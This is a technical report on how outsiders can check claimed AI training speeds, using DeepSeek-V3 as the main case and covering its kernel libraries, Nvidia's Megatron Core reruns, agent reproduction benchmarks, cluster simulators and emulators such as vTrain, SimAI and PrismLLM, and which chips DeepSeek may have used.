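DeepGEMM contains the FP8 matrix multiplication kernels. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* documentation reports that they reached 1,550 trillion FLOP per second on an H800 by April 2025, which is 78% of the chip's FP8 peak. The V3 run as a whole averaged about a fifth of that peak, so something other than matrix multiplication evidently kept it so low. But DeepSeek announced the DeepGEMM speed several months after it finished training V3, so the kernels used in the run may have been slower.

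DeepEP handles the traffic between experts. DeepSeek warns in the *DeepEP* documentation that the library may differ slightly from the code described in the V3 paper. DeepSeek measured 43 gigabytes per second between servers, out of a maximum of 50, using the batch and model dimensions of V3's pre-training. At that rate, the transfers in the V3 run would take about 20 days, near the upper end of the earlier estimate of 17 to 21. Anyone with two H800 servers and the same network cards can repeat the measurement.

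DeepSeek's FlashMLA speeds up V3's form of attention. The kernels its documentation lists are for processing a user's prompt and generating the answer, so they are less useful for checking a training claim.

The DualPipe library supplies the schedule, but users have to write their own function for overlapping a forward and a backward pass, tailored to their model (Li, Deng and Liang, *DualPipe*). That function determines how much communication the schedule can hide, and it is hard to write because the programmer has to decide when every operation runs on every chip. *Introducing Piper* (University of Washington, 2026) presents a system for programming such schedules and uses DualPipe as its example of why fine control is necessary.

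Outsiders have also found that part of DualPipe was unnecessary. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends, which requires two copies of the model's parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a "cut-in-half" version without this two-way flow. According to Sea AI Lab's *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, removing the two-way flow halves parameter memory but doubles the traffic between pipeline stages, which is small compared with the traffic between experts. An outsider checking a speedup therefore doesn't have to copy every feature in the description, because some may contribute nothing to the speed.

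### Which missing details cost the most speed

Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives an idea of how much each detail matters. Nvidia engineers tuned the company's training library for DeepSeek-V3 on two generations of chips and recorded what took up the time.

Communication matters most on Hopper chips. With each layer's experts spread over 64 H100s in eight servers, traffic between experts would have taken nearly 50% of each step using Nvidia's standard communication code. Running all of that communication at the same time as computation would make training almost twice as fast. A paper that doesn't explain how to overlap the two leaves out the most valuable part of the method.

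Even minor-looking settings that save memory can determine whether the overlap is possible. Overlapping needs extra memory for data in transit, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Nvidia's engineers had enough room because FP8 halved the memory needed for intermediate results. Someone who wrote excellent communication kernels but stored those results in 16 bits would run out of memory, turn off the overlap and perhaps conclude that the claimed speed was impossible.

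Precision also affects the speed of the arithmetic directly, though training speeds up by less than the peak rates suggest. On GB200s, switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak arithmetic rate but raised Nvidia's throughput only 1.22×. By Amdahl's law, this gain would result if 36% of the BF16 step became twice as fast. The estimate is rough because FP8 also adds conversion work and saves memory, but it is consistent with Nvidia's measurement that matrix multiplications take less than half of DeepSeek-V3's run time. They take about 70% in Llama 3 405B, which sends every token through the whole model.

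A kernel's speed depends on how many tokens each expert receives at once, which is easy to overlook. In an early test by DeepSeek, one matrix multiplication with 1,024 rows ran at 1,233 trillion FLOP per second. When the same rows were split among four experts, the rate fell 24%, to 932 trillion. An outsider who uses smaller batches than the developer may therefore measure a lower speed even with identical code.

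### How fast independent code trains DeepSeek-V3

Nvidia's results can also be compared directly with DeepSeek's claimed speed. The last column shows the measured FLOP rate divided by the chip's peak at the stated precision. Nvidia rates that peak at about 2,500 trillion FLOP per second in BF16 and 5,000 trillion in FP8 for both Blackwell chips.

| Code and chips | Precision | Tokens per second per chip | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | Share of peak |
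|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2,048 H800s | FP8 | 1,540 | 385 | 19% |
| Megatron Core, 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 1,412 | 368 | 19% |
| Megatron Core, 256 GB200s | BF16 | 3,298 | 857 | 34% |
| Megatron Core, 256 GB200s | FP8 | 4,020 | 1,048 | 21% |
| Megatron Core, 256 GB300s | FP8 | 4,730 | 1,233 | 25% |

Only the H100 row closely matches DeepSeek's hardware. On H100s, Nvidia's code processed 8% fewer tokens per second than DeepSeek reported. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.91 million GPU-hours instead of 2.664 million, or 59 days on 2,048 chips instead of 54. An outside team has therefore come close to the speed that many people doubted in early 2025.

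The gap would look smaller in the FLOP column, at 4%. Nvidia's figures imply about 261 billion FLOP per token and DeepSeek's about 250 billion, probably because Nvidia includes a small extra module that V3 uses in training to predict one more token ahead. Comparing tokens per second avoids this difference in FLOP counts, as long as both sides train the same model on sequences of the same length.

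On GB300s, Megatron Core is about three times as fast per chip as DeepSeek's code was on H800s. Most of that comes from the GB300's peak FP8 speed, which is 2.5 times as high. The remaining factor of about 1.2 is also partly due to hardware, because GB300 systems connect 72 chips by NVLink, so traffic between the 64 chips holding a layer's experts never crosses the slower links.

Three features of the H100 test weaken it as a check on DeepSeek. Nvidia's engineers used DeepEP for the traffic between experts, so the test relies on DeepSeek's own code for the hardest part of the job. The H100 also has faster NVLink than the H800. Finally, the benchmark forces tokens to spread evenly over the experts. In real training, some experts get more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the busier experts fall behind. DeepSeek says its load stayed well balanced throughout the run, which would make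 this last difference small.

TorchTitan is a training library from PyTorch's developers. They report that combining FP8 with DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, made pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on B200 chips up to 41% faster. This gain is relative to TorchTitan's earlier speed, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table, but it shows that DeepEP is useful in code that DeepSeek didn't write.

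### Why a failed rewrite proves less than a successful one

A successful rewrite shows that the claimed speed is attainable but, like a successful rerun, doesn't show that the developer attained it. Nvidia published its H100 result in 2026, 15 months after DeepSeek's report, and had the help of later software, so the same result may have been harder to achieve in 2024.

A rewrite can be slow for many reasons, even when the programmers are experts. Nvidia's JAX code for DeepSeek-V3 later ran nearly ten times as fast as it did at first, so its first speed was a poor guide to the hardware's limit. Megatron Core also improved, from the 1,233 trillion FLOP per second in the table to 1,648 trillion by July, although the settings may have differed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found that Nvidia's own program for running models worked poorly with DeepSeek's later V4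 model, and had to repair the code that launched one of the kernels.

How much a failure should count depends on how often the same team succeeds when a claim is true. Suppose an outsider considers a claim as likely to be true as false, and assumes that nobody can reproduce a false one. If the team would reproduce 40% of true claims, the probability that the claim is true after a failure is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

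so the failure has lowered it only from 50%. For a team that reproduces 95% of true claims, the same formula gives under 5%. Before attempting a disputed claim, a team can estimate its success rate by reimplementing some speedups that others have already confirmed.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests AI agents in this way. For each of 19 improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh gave the agent the code of the previous record and asked it to reproduce the next one, with or without a hint. The hint was pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a plain-text description, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. The researchers had rerun the human code on their own machines and gotten almost exactly the published times, so every speedup in the test was real.

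They scored each attempt by the fraction of the speedup it recovered:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new record is 8 minutes and the agent's time is 9.2 minutes, the fraction is 0.4. The table shows averages over the 19 tasks. The researchers tried five ways of organising the agent's search, and each entry is the best of the five, which makes the agents look somewhat better than they were.

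| Model | Pseudocode | Text description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. Even the best combination of model, hints and search recovered less than half. All 19 records were genuine, so it would have been wrong to treat these failures as evidence against them.

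The short paper is closest to what an outsider usually has. For o3-mini it was much less useful than pseudocode, which suggests that ordinary papers leave out important details, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the paper. Some failures clearly came more from a lack of skill than from missing information. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted the difficult change and produced code that crashed. When the researchers added documentation for a new PyTorch feature that one record depended on, the results got slightly worse.

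Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build each record on its own previous code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup and 20% of the second, and by the third its code showed no gain. DeepSeek-V3's techniques similarly depend on one another, since the overlap needs the memory that FP8 frees. A rewrite with one weak component can therefore lose more than that component's share of the speedup.

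All four models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. By June 2026, Recursive's automated system had beaten the best previous speedrun time, which requires knowing the same code at least as well. But beating a record is a different task from following a description, so that result doesn't give an updated figure for the fraction recovered.

### Does AI make rewriting cheap?

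AI agents have become much better at kernel programming since those tests. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* lists a result from August 2025 in which GEAK, AMD's kernel-writing agent, attempted 30 kernels that experts had already written. It got 19 right, and those 19 averaged 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions.

In November 2026, before its stock market listing, Anthropic made a far larger claim to prospective investors. It said its model Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD's MI355X chips in about three days with "basically no human intervention", and had ported or written almost 100% of the kernels. Anthropic estimated from past experience that such work used to take 6 to 12 months.

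This is a company's account of its own product, given while it was selling shares. A footnote on the slide limits the three days to prompt processing for one model, at "a useful level of performance". Prompt processing is the step where a model reads the user's text before answering. It is part of inference, the use of a finished model, so the claim doesn't cover the backward pass or optimizer used in training. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic hasn't said how fast the model ran on AMD's chips compared with Nvidia's, so the kernels could be correct but several times slower than good ones.

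The job was also easier than working from a paper. Anthropic already ran its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so Claude presumably had working code to translate and correct outputs to compare with, whereas an outsider starts with only a few pages of description.

Still, if the claim is even roughly right, writing the code is no longer the main cost of reimplementing arithmetic kernels. Running it remains expensive. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says each agent needs GPUs to test its code and reports that a shortage of them inside AMD has held this work back. At the rental price of $24 an hour for a server with eight H100s, each GPU costs $3 an hour. Testing traffic among 64 chips requires eight servers, so three days of trial and error would cost about $14,000. Testing the schedule on 1,024 chips, the number Nvidia used, would cost about $3,000 an hour, if the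 outsider could find that many chips with suitable links between them.

### DeepSeek's versions for Huawei chips

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of its libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists Ascend support for DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA, two smaller libraries and TileLang, a language for writing kernels. DeepSeek says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart (ITHome, *DeepSeek 开源面向华为昇腾算力平台的基础设施组件，与英伟达平台一一对应*). The new DeepGEMM keeps the Nvidia version's package name and commands, so developers can switch chips with few changes to their own programs (TechRadar, *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*).

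Porting code to a different chip tests whether the programmers know exactly what each kernel must compute. If the new version gives the same results, those results don't depend on a peculiarity of Nvidia's hardware. But these ports are weak evidence about the description in the V3 paper, because DeepSeek wrote them itself with full support from Huawei, as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* reports. It would have been a stricter test if outsiders had written them from the paper alone.

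The ports also can't confirm how fast the V3 run was. Much of what made it fast was specific to the H800: the workaround for 14-bit sums, the PTX instructions, and the division of traffic between InfiniBand and NVLink. Programmers have to replace these features when they port the code to another chip. A slow Ascend version would therefore not count against DeepSeek's claim for the H800, and a fast one would add little support.

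DeepSeek reached 99.8% of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical peak in BF16 matrix multiplication under some conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). A result so close to the limit should be checked, but few outsiders can do so because DeepSeek ran its published benchmarks on a proof-of-concept hardware and software kit that, according to TechRadar, it does not distribute publicly. It is also uncertain which peak the 99.8% refers to, because Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores, and each has its own peak.

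Even if the 99.8% figure is right, it applies to a single operation. DeepSeek's matrix multiplication reached 78% of the FP8 peak on the H800, while the V3 training run averaged 19%, so the kernel figure is a poor guide to how fast a cluster of Ascend chips would train a model.

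## Simulating a cluster that outsiders cannot rent

Many claims concern clusters that no outsider could rent for a test. Even 1,024 H100s cost about $3,000 an hour, and SpaceX's cluster has 220,000 GB300s. An outsider can instead simulate the run, which means predicting how long a training step takes from a model of the chips, the network and the software. Cloud companies and AI developers build simulators to compare settings before they commit a real cluster to a run. These simulators can also help an outsider estimate whether the cluster in an announcement could have trained the model in the time claimed.

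### How a simulator predicts a training step

A training run repeats almost the same step many thousands of times, so a simulator only has to predict one. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LM-SimBench*, break the work into five stages that most simulators share:

1. List the operations, such as matrix multiplications and transfers of data, that follow from the model's design and the plan for splitting it.
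2. Assign each operation to a chip and each transfer to a group of chips.
3. Link each operation to the ones that must finish before it can start.
4. Estimate how long each operation and transfer takes, from measurements or from a formula.
5. Start everything as soon as its inputs are ready and its chip or link is free. The step ends when the last chip finishes.

The most important transfer is often the all-reduce, in which chips average their gradients. Bang, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *vTrain*, estimate its time between servers with a formula from Nvidia, where n is the number of chips:

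all-reduce time = (data / bandwidth) × 2(n − 1) / n

The 13-billion-parameter model from the first section has 26 gigabytes of gradients. With 64 chips and links of 25 gigabytes per second, the formula gives about 2 seconds.

How much the time spent on communication lengthens the step depends on the schedule. Suppose a model has four layers, each with a backward pass of 1 second, and the software averages the gradients in two bundles that take 1.5 seconds each. The first bundle is ready after 2 seconds, and the software sends it while the chips compute the other two layers. The second is ready after 4 seconds, when all four layers are done. The longest chain of dependent operations is therefore four layers and one transfer, so the simulator predicts 5.5 seconds. If the software sent both bundles at the end, the same work would take 7 seconds.

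The length of a run is the step time multiplied by the number of steps. DeepSeek-V3's 54 days correspond to about 235,000 steps of 19.9 seconds each. A 5% error in the simulated step time would change the estimated length of that run by 2.7 days.

### Formulas and measured kernels

The simplest simulators calculate all timings from formulas. They need only data-sheet figures and some assumptions about efficiency, so they can handle hardware that nobody has assembled, though nobody can then check the results against a real run. Epoch AI used its own simulator to estimate that 16 million graphics cards from 2012 could have trained a model as big as GPT-4 in three months. At about $300 each, the cards alone would have cost around $5 billion.

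Trace-driven simulators use arithmetic times measured on a real chip instead of calculating them from formulas. vTrain, for example, runs each type of operation on one GPU and records which kernels run and how long each takes. It needs few measurements because language models stack many identical layers. Simulating a training plan then takes seconds on an ordinary server.

Bang and colleagues compared vTrain's predictions with real training steps. The average error was 8.37% on a single server with eight A100s, over 1,440 combinations of model and settings. On 512 A100s it was 14.73%, over 116 combinations. They found that an all-reduce inside a server takes on average 30% longer during real training than when it runs alone. vTrain doesn't account for this slowdown, for servers that lag behind, or for messages that compete for the same switch.

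These omissions tend to make predictions too fast. All six predictions that Bang and colleagues list for clusters of 64, 256 and 512 GPUs are too fast, by 6 to 26%. vTrain still ranked the faster plan higher at each cluster size. That ranking is enough for an engineer choosing between plans, but an outsider checking a claim needs an accurate time.

Simulators' published errors are hard to compare because each team tests on its own models and hardware. Dong and colleagues ran vTrain and Calculon, a formula-based simulator, on the same six configurations of a 1.8-billion-parameter model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Calculon's average error was 8.88% and vTrain's was 1.86%, but vTrain had the advantage of measurements from ten other configurations on the same system. In a related test, vTrain's error was 2.08% with ten sets of measurements and 11.77% with six that covered fewer ways of splitting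 the model.

A simulator can predict the total accurately and still get parts of it wrong. In the same study, vTrain's error was 136%, on a scale that ends at 200%, for communication that didn't overlap with computation. If the error were the same in every case, predictions and measurements would differ by about a factor of five. Either this communication took up little of the step or other errors offset this one, so the 1.86% error in the total doesn't show how well vTrain simulates the links.

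### Simulating the network

Network simulators model the messages between chips in much more detail. ASTRA-sim is an older, open-source example. According to Dong and colleagues, its developers checked one version's network formulas against all-reduce times on V100 chips. That test doesn't establish how well ASTRA-sim predicts the time for a whole training step.

*SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator from Alibaba that follows individual packets. The developers run the real training software on one server made to look like a full cluster. A modified NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, lists every message instead of sending it. The simulator then moves the packets through a virtual copy of the network. An early version needed over 24 hours to simulate a step that 128 real GPUs finish in two seconds, so the developers had to speed it up considerably.

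SimAI's developers tested it against real clusters of 128 to 1,024 A100s and H100s. Its results differed from the real clusters' by 1.9% on average, and were within 4% for whole training steps even at 1,024 GPUs. ASTRA-sim was far less accurate in their tests. For messages inside a server, its average error was 74.8% on A100s and 51.7% on H100s, while SimAI's was 3.9% and 2.3%. For one exchange of small messages between servers, ASTRA-sim's error grew from 45.9% on 128 GPUs to 530.2% on 512.

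Two other teams report comparable accuracy. ByteDance's *Charon* (2026) reports errors below 3.74% for training on a large GPU cluster. In *Accelerating Design Space Exploration for LLM Training Systems with Multi-experiment Parallel Simulation*, Gui, Gao and colleagues report errors below 3.0% against real training on clusters of up to 54,000 GPUs, a test that hardly any outsider could repeat.

Packet-level detail doesn't help if the simulator leaves out part of the training method. When engineers at Alibaba and elsewhere later applied SimAI to mixture-of-experts models, it underestimated the step time by 77.2% on average. A step that really takes 10 seconds would appear to take 2.3, so an impossible speed claim could look plausible. The engineers attribute the error to SimAI leaving out idle time in the pipeline and the work of sending tokens to experts. SimAI's own tests had used GPT-3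 and LLaMA, which have no experts.

### Emulating thousands of GPUs with two servers

Emulation avoids much of this modelling by running the real training software on a few chips and imitating the rest of the cluster. *Phantora* (2025) runs the software almost unchanged but simulates the GPU and network operations, using a single GPU. *Maya* (2025) works in a similar way and reports errors within 5% on clusters ranging from small V100 ones to large H100 ones.

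PrismLLM, which Xi, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*, introduced, keeps real GPUs and real messages for the part of the job under study. A training job normally runs one process on each GPU, and PrismLLM has to learn what every process does without having a GPU for each. It works in four steps:

1. Record the order of operations. A coordinator program loads as many processes as there are GPUs. When a process needs data from one that isn't loaded, the coordinator saves it and loads another. Once all the participants in an exchange have reached it, the coordinator carries out the exchange on the main processor and lets them continue.
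2. Measure the times. Eight processes run on the eight GPUs of one server, while a second server imitates the others. Then the next eight take their turn, until every process has run on a real GPU.
3. Align the timelines. If one group's record shows a message arriving before another group's record shows it leaving, PrismLLM shifts the arrival. In one test, leaving out this step cut the predicted time from 5.7 to 5.13 seconds, an error of 10%.
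4. Run the emulation. The processes of interest run the real program. The imitated ones wait for the recorded time instead of computing, then send and receive real messages.

The first step can be slow because saving and reloading the contents of one 80-gigabyte GPU can take more than two minutes. A 128-GPU job also needs about 10 terabytes of memory for the saved processes. Users who know their program well can supply the exchanged data themselves, which lets each process run without waiting for the others. Four GPUs can then run a job of 1,024 processes in 256 rounds, or fewer if many of the processes do identical work.

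The second server also can't hold thousands of imitated processes, since a simple version ran out of memory at 1,024. PrismLLM therefore creates only those that exchange messages directly with the real ones, and adjusts what they send so that the sums stay correct. If the correct total is 100 and the two real chips will contribute 3 and 5, the imitated neighbour sends 92.

Xi and colleagues tested PrismLLM against real runs on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, using three mixture-of-experts models with 235 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. The average error in step time was 0.58% and the largest was 1.98%. In a separate test of different training settings, the prediction was off by 3% when the optimizer's data was kept outside the GPU. Real step times varied by up to 5% with the standard settings, so noise may account for much of the error.

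They also emulated 8,192 GPUs in under 80 minutes, but their test cluster had only 2,048, so they had no real run to compare with. The emulation used 32 servers with eight GPUs each, or 3.1% of the emulated number. The paper gives less than 0.4%, apparently because it divides the number of servers by the number of GPUs. At the H100 rental price of $24 per server-hour, 80 minutes on those servers would cost about $1,000, while one hour on 8,192 real GPUs would cost about $25,000.

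The main obstacle for an outsider is that PrismLLM needs the training program and the same type of chip as the cluster it imitates. If the developer's code is private, the outsider can emulate a reimplementation. The result shows how fast the reimplementation would run on the full cluster and reveals problems that don't appear on a few servers.

### Who measured the error

The table lists average errors in step time, together with who ran each test.

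| Simulator or emulator | Tested by | Test | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculon | Dong and colleagues | 1.8-billion-parameter model, Ascend chips | 8.88% |
| vTrain | Dong and colleagues | Same configurations | 1.86% |
| vTrain | Its developers | 8 A100s | 8.37% |
| vTrain | Its developers | 512 A100s | 14.73% |
| SimAI | Its developers | Models without experts, up to 1,024 GPUs | 1.9% |
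| SimAI | Xi and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts models, 512–2,048 GPUs | 77.2% |
| Phantora | Xi and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter model, 32 GPUs | 12%, rising to 64% for short texts |
| Maya | Its developers | V100 clusters to large H100 clusters | Within 5% |
| PrismLLM | Its developers | Mixture-of-experts models, 512–2,048 GPUs | 0.58% |

Developers have an incentive to make rival tools look inaccurate, just as they have an incentive to choose a weak baseline for a speedup. Deliberate unfairness to SimAI is less likely, because SimAI and PrismLLM both come from Alibaba and share some developers. The gap between 1.9% and 77.2% more plausibly comes from the change of model. Before using any simulator to check DeepSeek-V3, an outsider should look for a test of that simulator on a mixture-of-experts model of similar size.

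### What weaker links would cost

Simulation can answer a question that a test on rented chips often can't, namely how fast the same run would have been with different links. Suppose a training step needs 10 seconds of computation. Its communication takes 4 seconds on a slow link and 1.8 seconds on a fast one. If the software hides some of the communication behind computation, then

step time = computation + communication × (1 − share hidden)

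| Share of communication hidden | Step on slow link | Step on fast link | Speedup from fast link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 s | 11.8 s | 1.19× |
| 50% | 12 s | 10.9 s | 1.10× |
| 90% | 10.4 s | 10.18 s | 1.02× |
| 100% | 10 s | 10 s | None |

The better a developer hides communication, the less an outsider can learn about the links from the training speed. When 90% of it is hidden, the training times for the two links differ by about 2%, and only a simulator as accurate as the best results in the previous table could detect that difference. When all of it is hidden, even a perfect simulator would predict the same time for both links.

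The outsider usually doesn't know the hidden share either. A published step time of 10.9 seconds would fit the fast link with half the communication hidden or the slow link with 78% hidden. DeepSeek designed V3's schedule for nearly complete overlap, so outsiders can infer little about its link speed from its published training speed.

Slow links do lengthen a training step if communication takes longer than computation. If the slow link in the example needed 12 seconds, the step would take at least 12 seconds, however good the schedule was. A developer who claimed 10 seconds would need faster links or a method that sends less data.

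Wang and colleagues simulated a similar choice when Alibaba was designing its servers. For GPT-3 on 1,024 H100s, raising the network speed from 200 to 400 gigabits per second per GPU improved performance by 19%. For the H20, an Nvidia chip with slower arithmetic, the same change improved it by only 6%. If the upgrade halved the time chips spent waiting for the network, they had been waiting for roughly a third of each training step on the H100 and a ninth on the H20. Slower arithmetic gives data more time to cross the network while the chips are computing, which makes it harder to infer the speed of the links from the length of a step.

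### Fitting a simulator to real measurements

Every simulator uses some numbers that aren't on a data sheet, such as the share of a link's rated speed that messages really achieve. Users normally calibrate these numbers by adjusting them until the predictions match measurements, but different adjustments can match equally well. Suppose a training step on the slow link really takes 14 seconds. A simulator could match that with 10 seconds of computation and 4 seconds of communication that don't overlap, or with 12 seconds of computation and half of the communication hidden behind it. The first version predicts 11.8 seconds on the fast link and the second predicts 12.9, and users can't tell which is right from the slow-link measurement alone.

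Lahmer, Seibel and colleagues (2026), in *CALIPER*, propose a procedure that reduces this problem. The user looks up properties such as the number of chips and the rated link speed, and adjusts only the unknown numbers, within plausible limits. The user then tests the result on measurements that were not used in the adjustment. On a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, the average error in these tests was below 5%, but the tests covered exchanges between chips, not complete training steps.

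By that standard, vTrain's result on 512 GPUs is only partly a test. Bang and colleagues tried different values for the usable share of the network's speed and kept the one with the lowest average error, apparently on the same 116 measurements that gave the 14.73%. That value was 100%, although real links, including DeepSeek's, fall short of their rated speed. It probably offset another error in the model, so it might not work for a different network.

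An outsider who can't get the right chip has to scale times measured on another one. Wang and colleagues found that scaling all kernels alike gave errors of up to 25.1%. Scaling some kernels by arithmetic speed and others by memory bandwidth brought the error in total computing time down to 13–15%. With the real chip, that error was at most 3.1%.

Unpublished kernels cause a similar difficulty, because the outsider has to assume how fast they are. With PrismLLM, the outsider can measure how an assumed speed would affect the whole step by inserting a dummy kernel that does no useful work but occupies the GPU for the assumed time. Unlike Amdahl's law, this method accounts for overlap, but it can't show whether anyone could write a real kernel that fast.

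Simulators often leave out broken and slow machines as well. Xi and colleagues describe a training job in which one overheating GPU lowered its clock speed, and every step went from 5.63 to 6.38 seconds because the other chips had to wait for it. Uneven traffic to experts early in training can add more than 5% to the time a step takes, but SimAI assumes the traffic is even. Clusters that mix chip types, as xAI's reportedly did, are even harder to simulate. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025) notes that ASTRA-sim and SimAI lack the features to represent them. Estimating the length of a run by multiplying the time for one good step by the number of steps also omits the time lost to restarts.

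### Ruling out a claim with a range of assumptions

An outsider can reject a claim without knowing the exact values. In the example, suppose computation could take 8 to 10 seconds depending on the unpublished kernels, the links could be slow or fast, and the software could hide any share of the communication. The step would then take between 8 and 14 seconds, so no combination allows a claimed step of 6 seconds. That claim would fail even if the simulator's times were 15% too long, because the minimum would then be about 7 seconds. A claim of 9 seconds fits many combinations, and the simulation can't show which of them, if any, the developer used.

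Such a range can be much narrower than the limits from simple arithmetic. If all of DeepSeek-V3's computation ran at the best speed DeepSeek has published for its matrix multiplication kernel, it would take 12 days, compared with nine at the chips' peak rate. A simulator can add slower operations, gaps in the pipeline and communication that can't overlap with computation, each of which raises the minimum time further. Emulation can also rule out a training plan that doesn't fit in the chips' memory. PrismLLM predicted memory use to within 0.01%.

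How much an outsider can trust a simulator's rejection of a claim depends on which way the simulator errs. vTrain's six listed predictions and SimAI's results for mixture-of-experts models all underestimated the time taken. If a simulator with that bias still predicts a longer time than the developer announced, there is strong reason to doubt the claim. A false rejection is more likely when the simulator underestimates overlap or its user overlooks a technique that the developer used. Epoch AI's first estimate of DeepSeek-V3's traffic left out several such techniques, and varying the kernel speeds wouldn't have corrected that. Outsiders therefore have to vary the methods they simulate as well as the numbers, and they may still miss a method that the developer invented.

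If the simulated time matches the claim, a cluster of that kind could probably have done the work in that time, provided the simulator has passed tests on similar models and hardware. Like the arithmetic, the simulation can't show that the run took place or which chips it used, because the number of chips, the training plan and the token count all come from the announcement.

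## Which chips were actually used

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Arithmetic and Nvidia's own code both suggest that such a cluster could have done the work in 54 days, but so could many other clusters. Policymakers care which chips were used because US export rules let Chinese companies buy some Nvidia chips and not others. Forecasters need to know the chip whenever a developer states a speedup in chip-hours.

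### The same speed from different clusters

Dividing V3's training compute by its run time gives the total speed of the cluster:

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP / 4.7 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Any cluster that delivers this speed finishes on the same day. The table shows the MFU that different clusters would need to reach that speed, measured against each chip's BF16 peak.

| Cluster | Peak per chip (FLOP per second) | MFU needed |
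|---|---|---|
| 4,096 H800s or H100s | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |
| 2,048 H800s or H100s | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 35% |
| 1,024 H800s or H100s | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 69% |
| 10,000 A100s | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | 22% |
| 800 GB200s | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 35% |

An outsider can judge that the 1,024-chip cluster is unlikely to have been used, because each chip would have had to run almost twice as fast as H100s did with Nvidia's tuned code. The same calculation can't rule out the larger Hopper cluster or the A100s, since either could have done the training even if it ran inefficiently. GB200s reached customers too late to have trained V3, but the calculation also applies to models trained since.

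A published speed therefore sets a minimum for the hardware but no maximum. Sceptics suspect DeepSeek of having used more or better chips than it admitted, and a successful rerun on 2,048 H800s would not rule that out. Outsiders can also infer little from the speed about the links between the chips if the software hides most of the communication.

Forecasters can make large errors by assuming the wrong chip. Suppose a developer announces only that a run took one million GPU-hours. At 35% of the BF16 peak, that is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Hopper chips and 3.2 × 10²⁴ on Blackwell chips. If the run used Blackwell, a forecaster who assumed Hopper would underestimate the compute by a factor of 2.5 and attribute the difference to better algorithms. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, 3× a year, this would overstate the developer's progress by ten months. The mistake is harmless if the developer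 also publishes the model's size and token count, because the compute can be calculated from those without knowing the chip.

### What DeepSeek owned

Analysts have tried to narrow the possibilities by estimating how many chips a company has. The best-known estimate is in *DeepSeek Debates* by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), which SemiAnalysis published a month after the V3 report. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and around 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, which Nvidia was still allowed to sell in China. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export restrictions.

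The estimate is plausible, but Patel and colleagues present the figures as what they "believe" and refer readers to a separate model for the details. People have often misquoted the estimate as 50,000 H100s, which would be a far more powerful fleet.

Even an exact inventory of DeepSeek's chips wouldn't show which ones trained V3. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek named are about a fifth of its estimated H800s, so the estimate is consistent with the company's account, but it is equally consistent with others. If all 20,000 H800s and H100s ran at V3's speed per chip, pre-training would take five and a half days. However, companies rarely use all their chips for one run, partly because, as Patel and colleagues point out, the chips are usually spread over several places.

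The same analysts note that DeepSeek's paper on R1 doesn't mention compute, and argue that the company left it out to avoid revealing how many GPUs it had. That may be right, but companies omit such figures for many reasons, and most of DeepSeek's competitors publish less than it does. An inventory is most useful for disproving claims that a company used more chips than it could have had. For example, if a company could not have obtained more than 2,000 chips, its claim of a run on 10,000 would be false.

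### Reports of Blackwell chips

Whether a Chinese lab used Blackwell chips is a more serious question than whether it used H100s, because the United States has never allowed the general sale of Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia's filing for the quarter ending in July 2026 lists the B200 and a GB200 system among products that need an export license for China (Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*).

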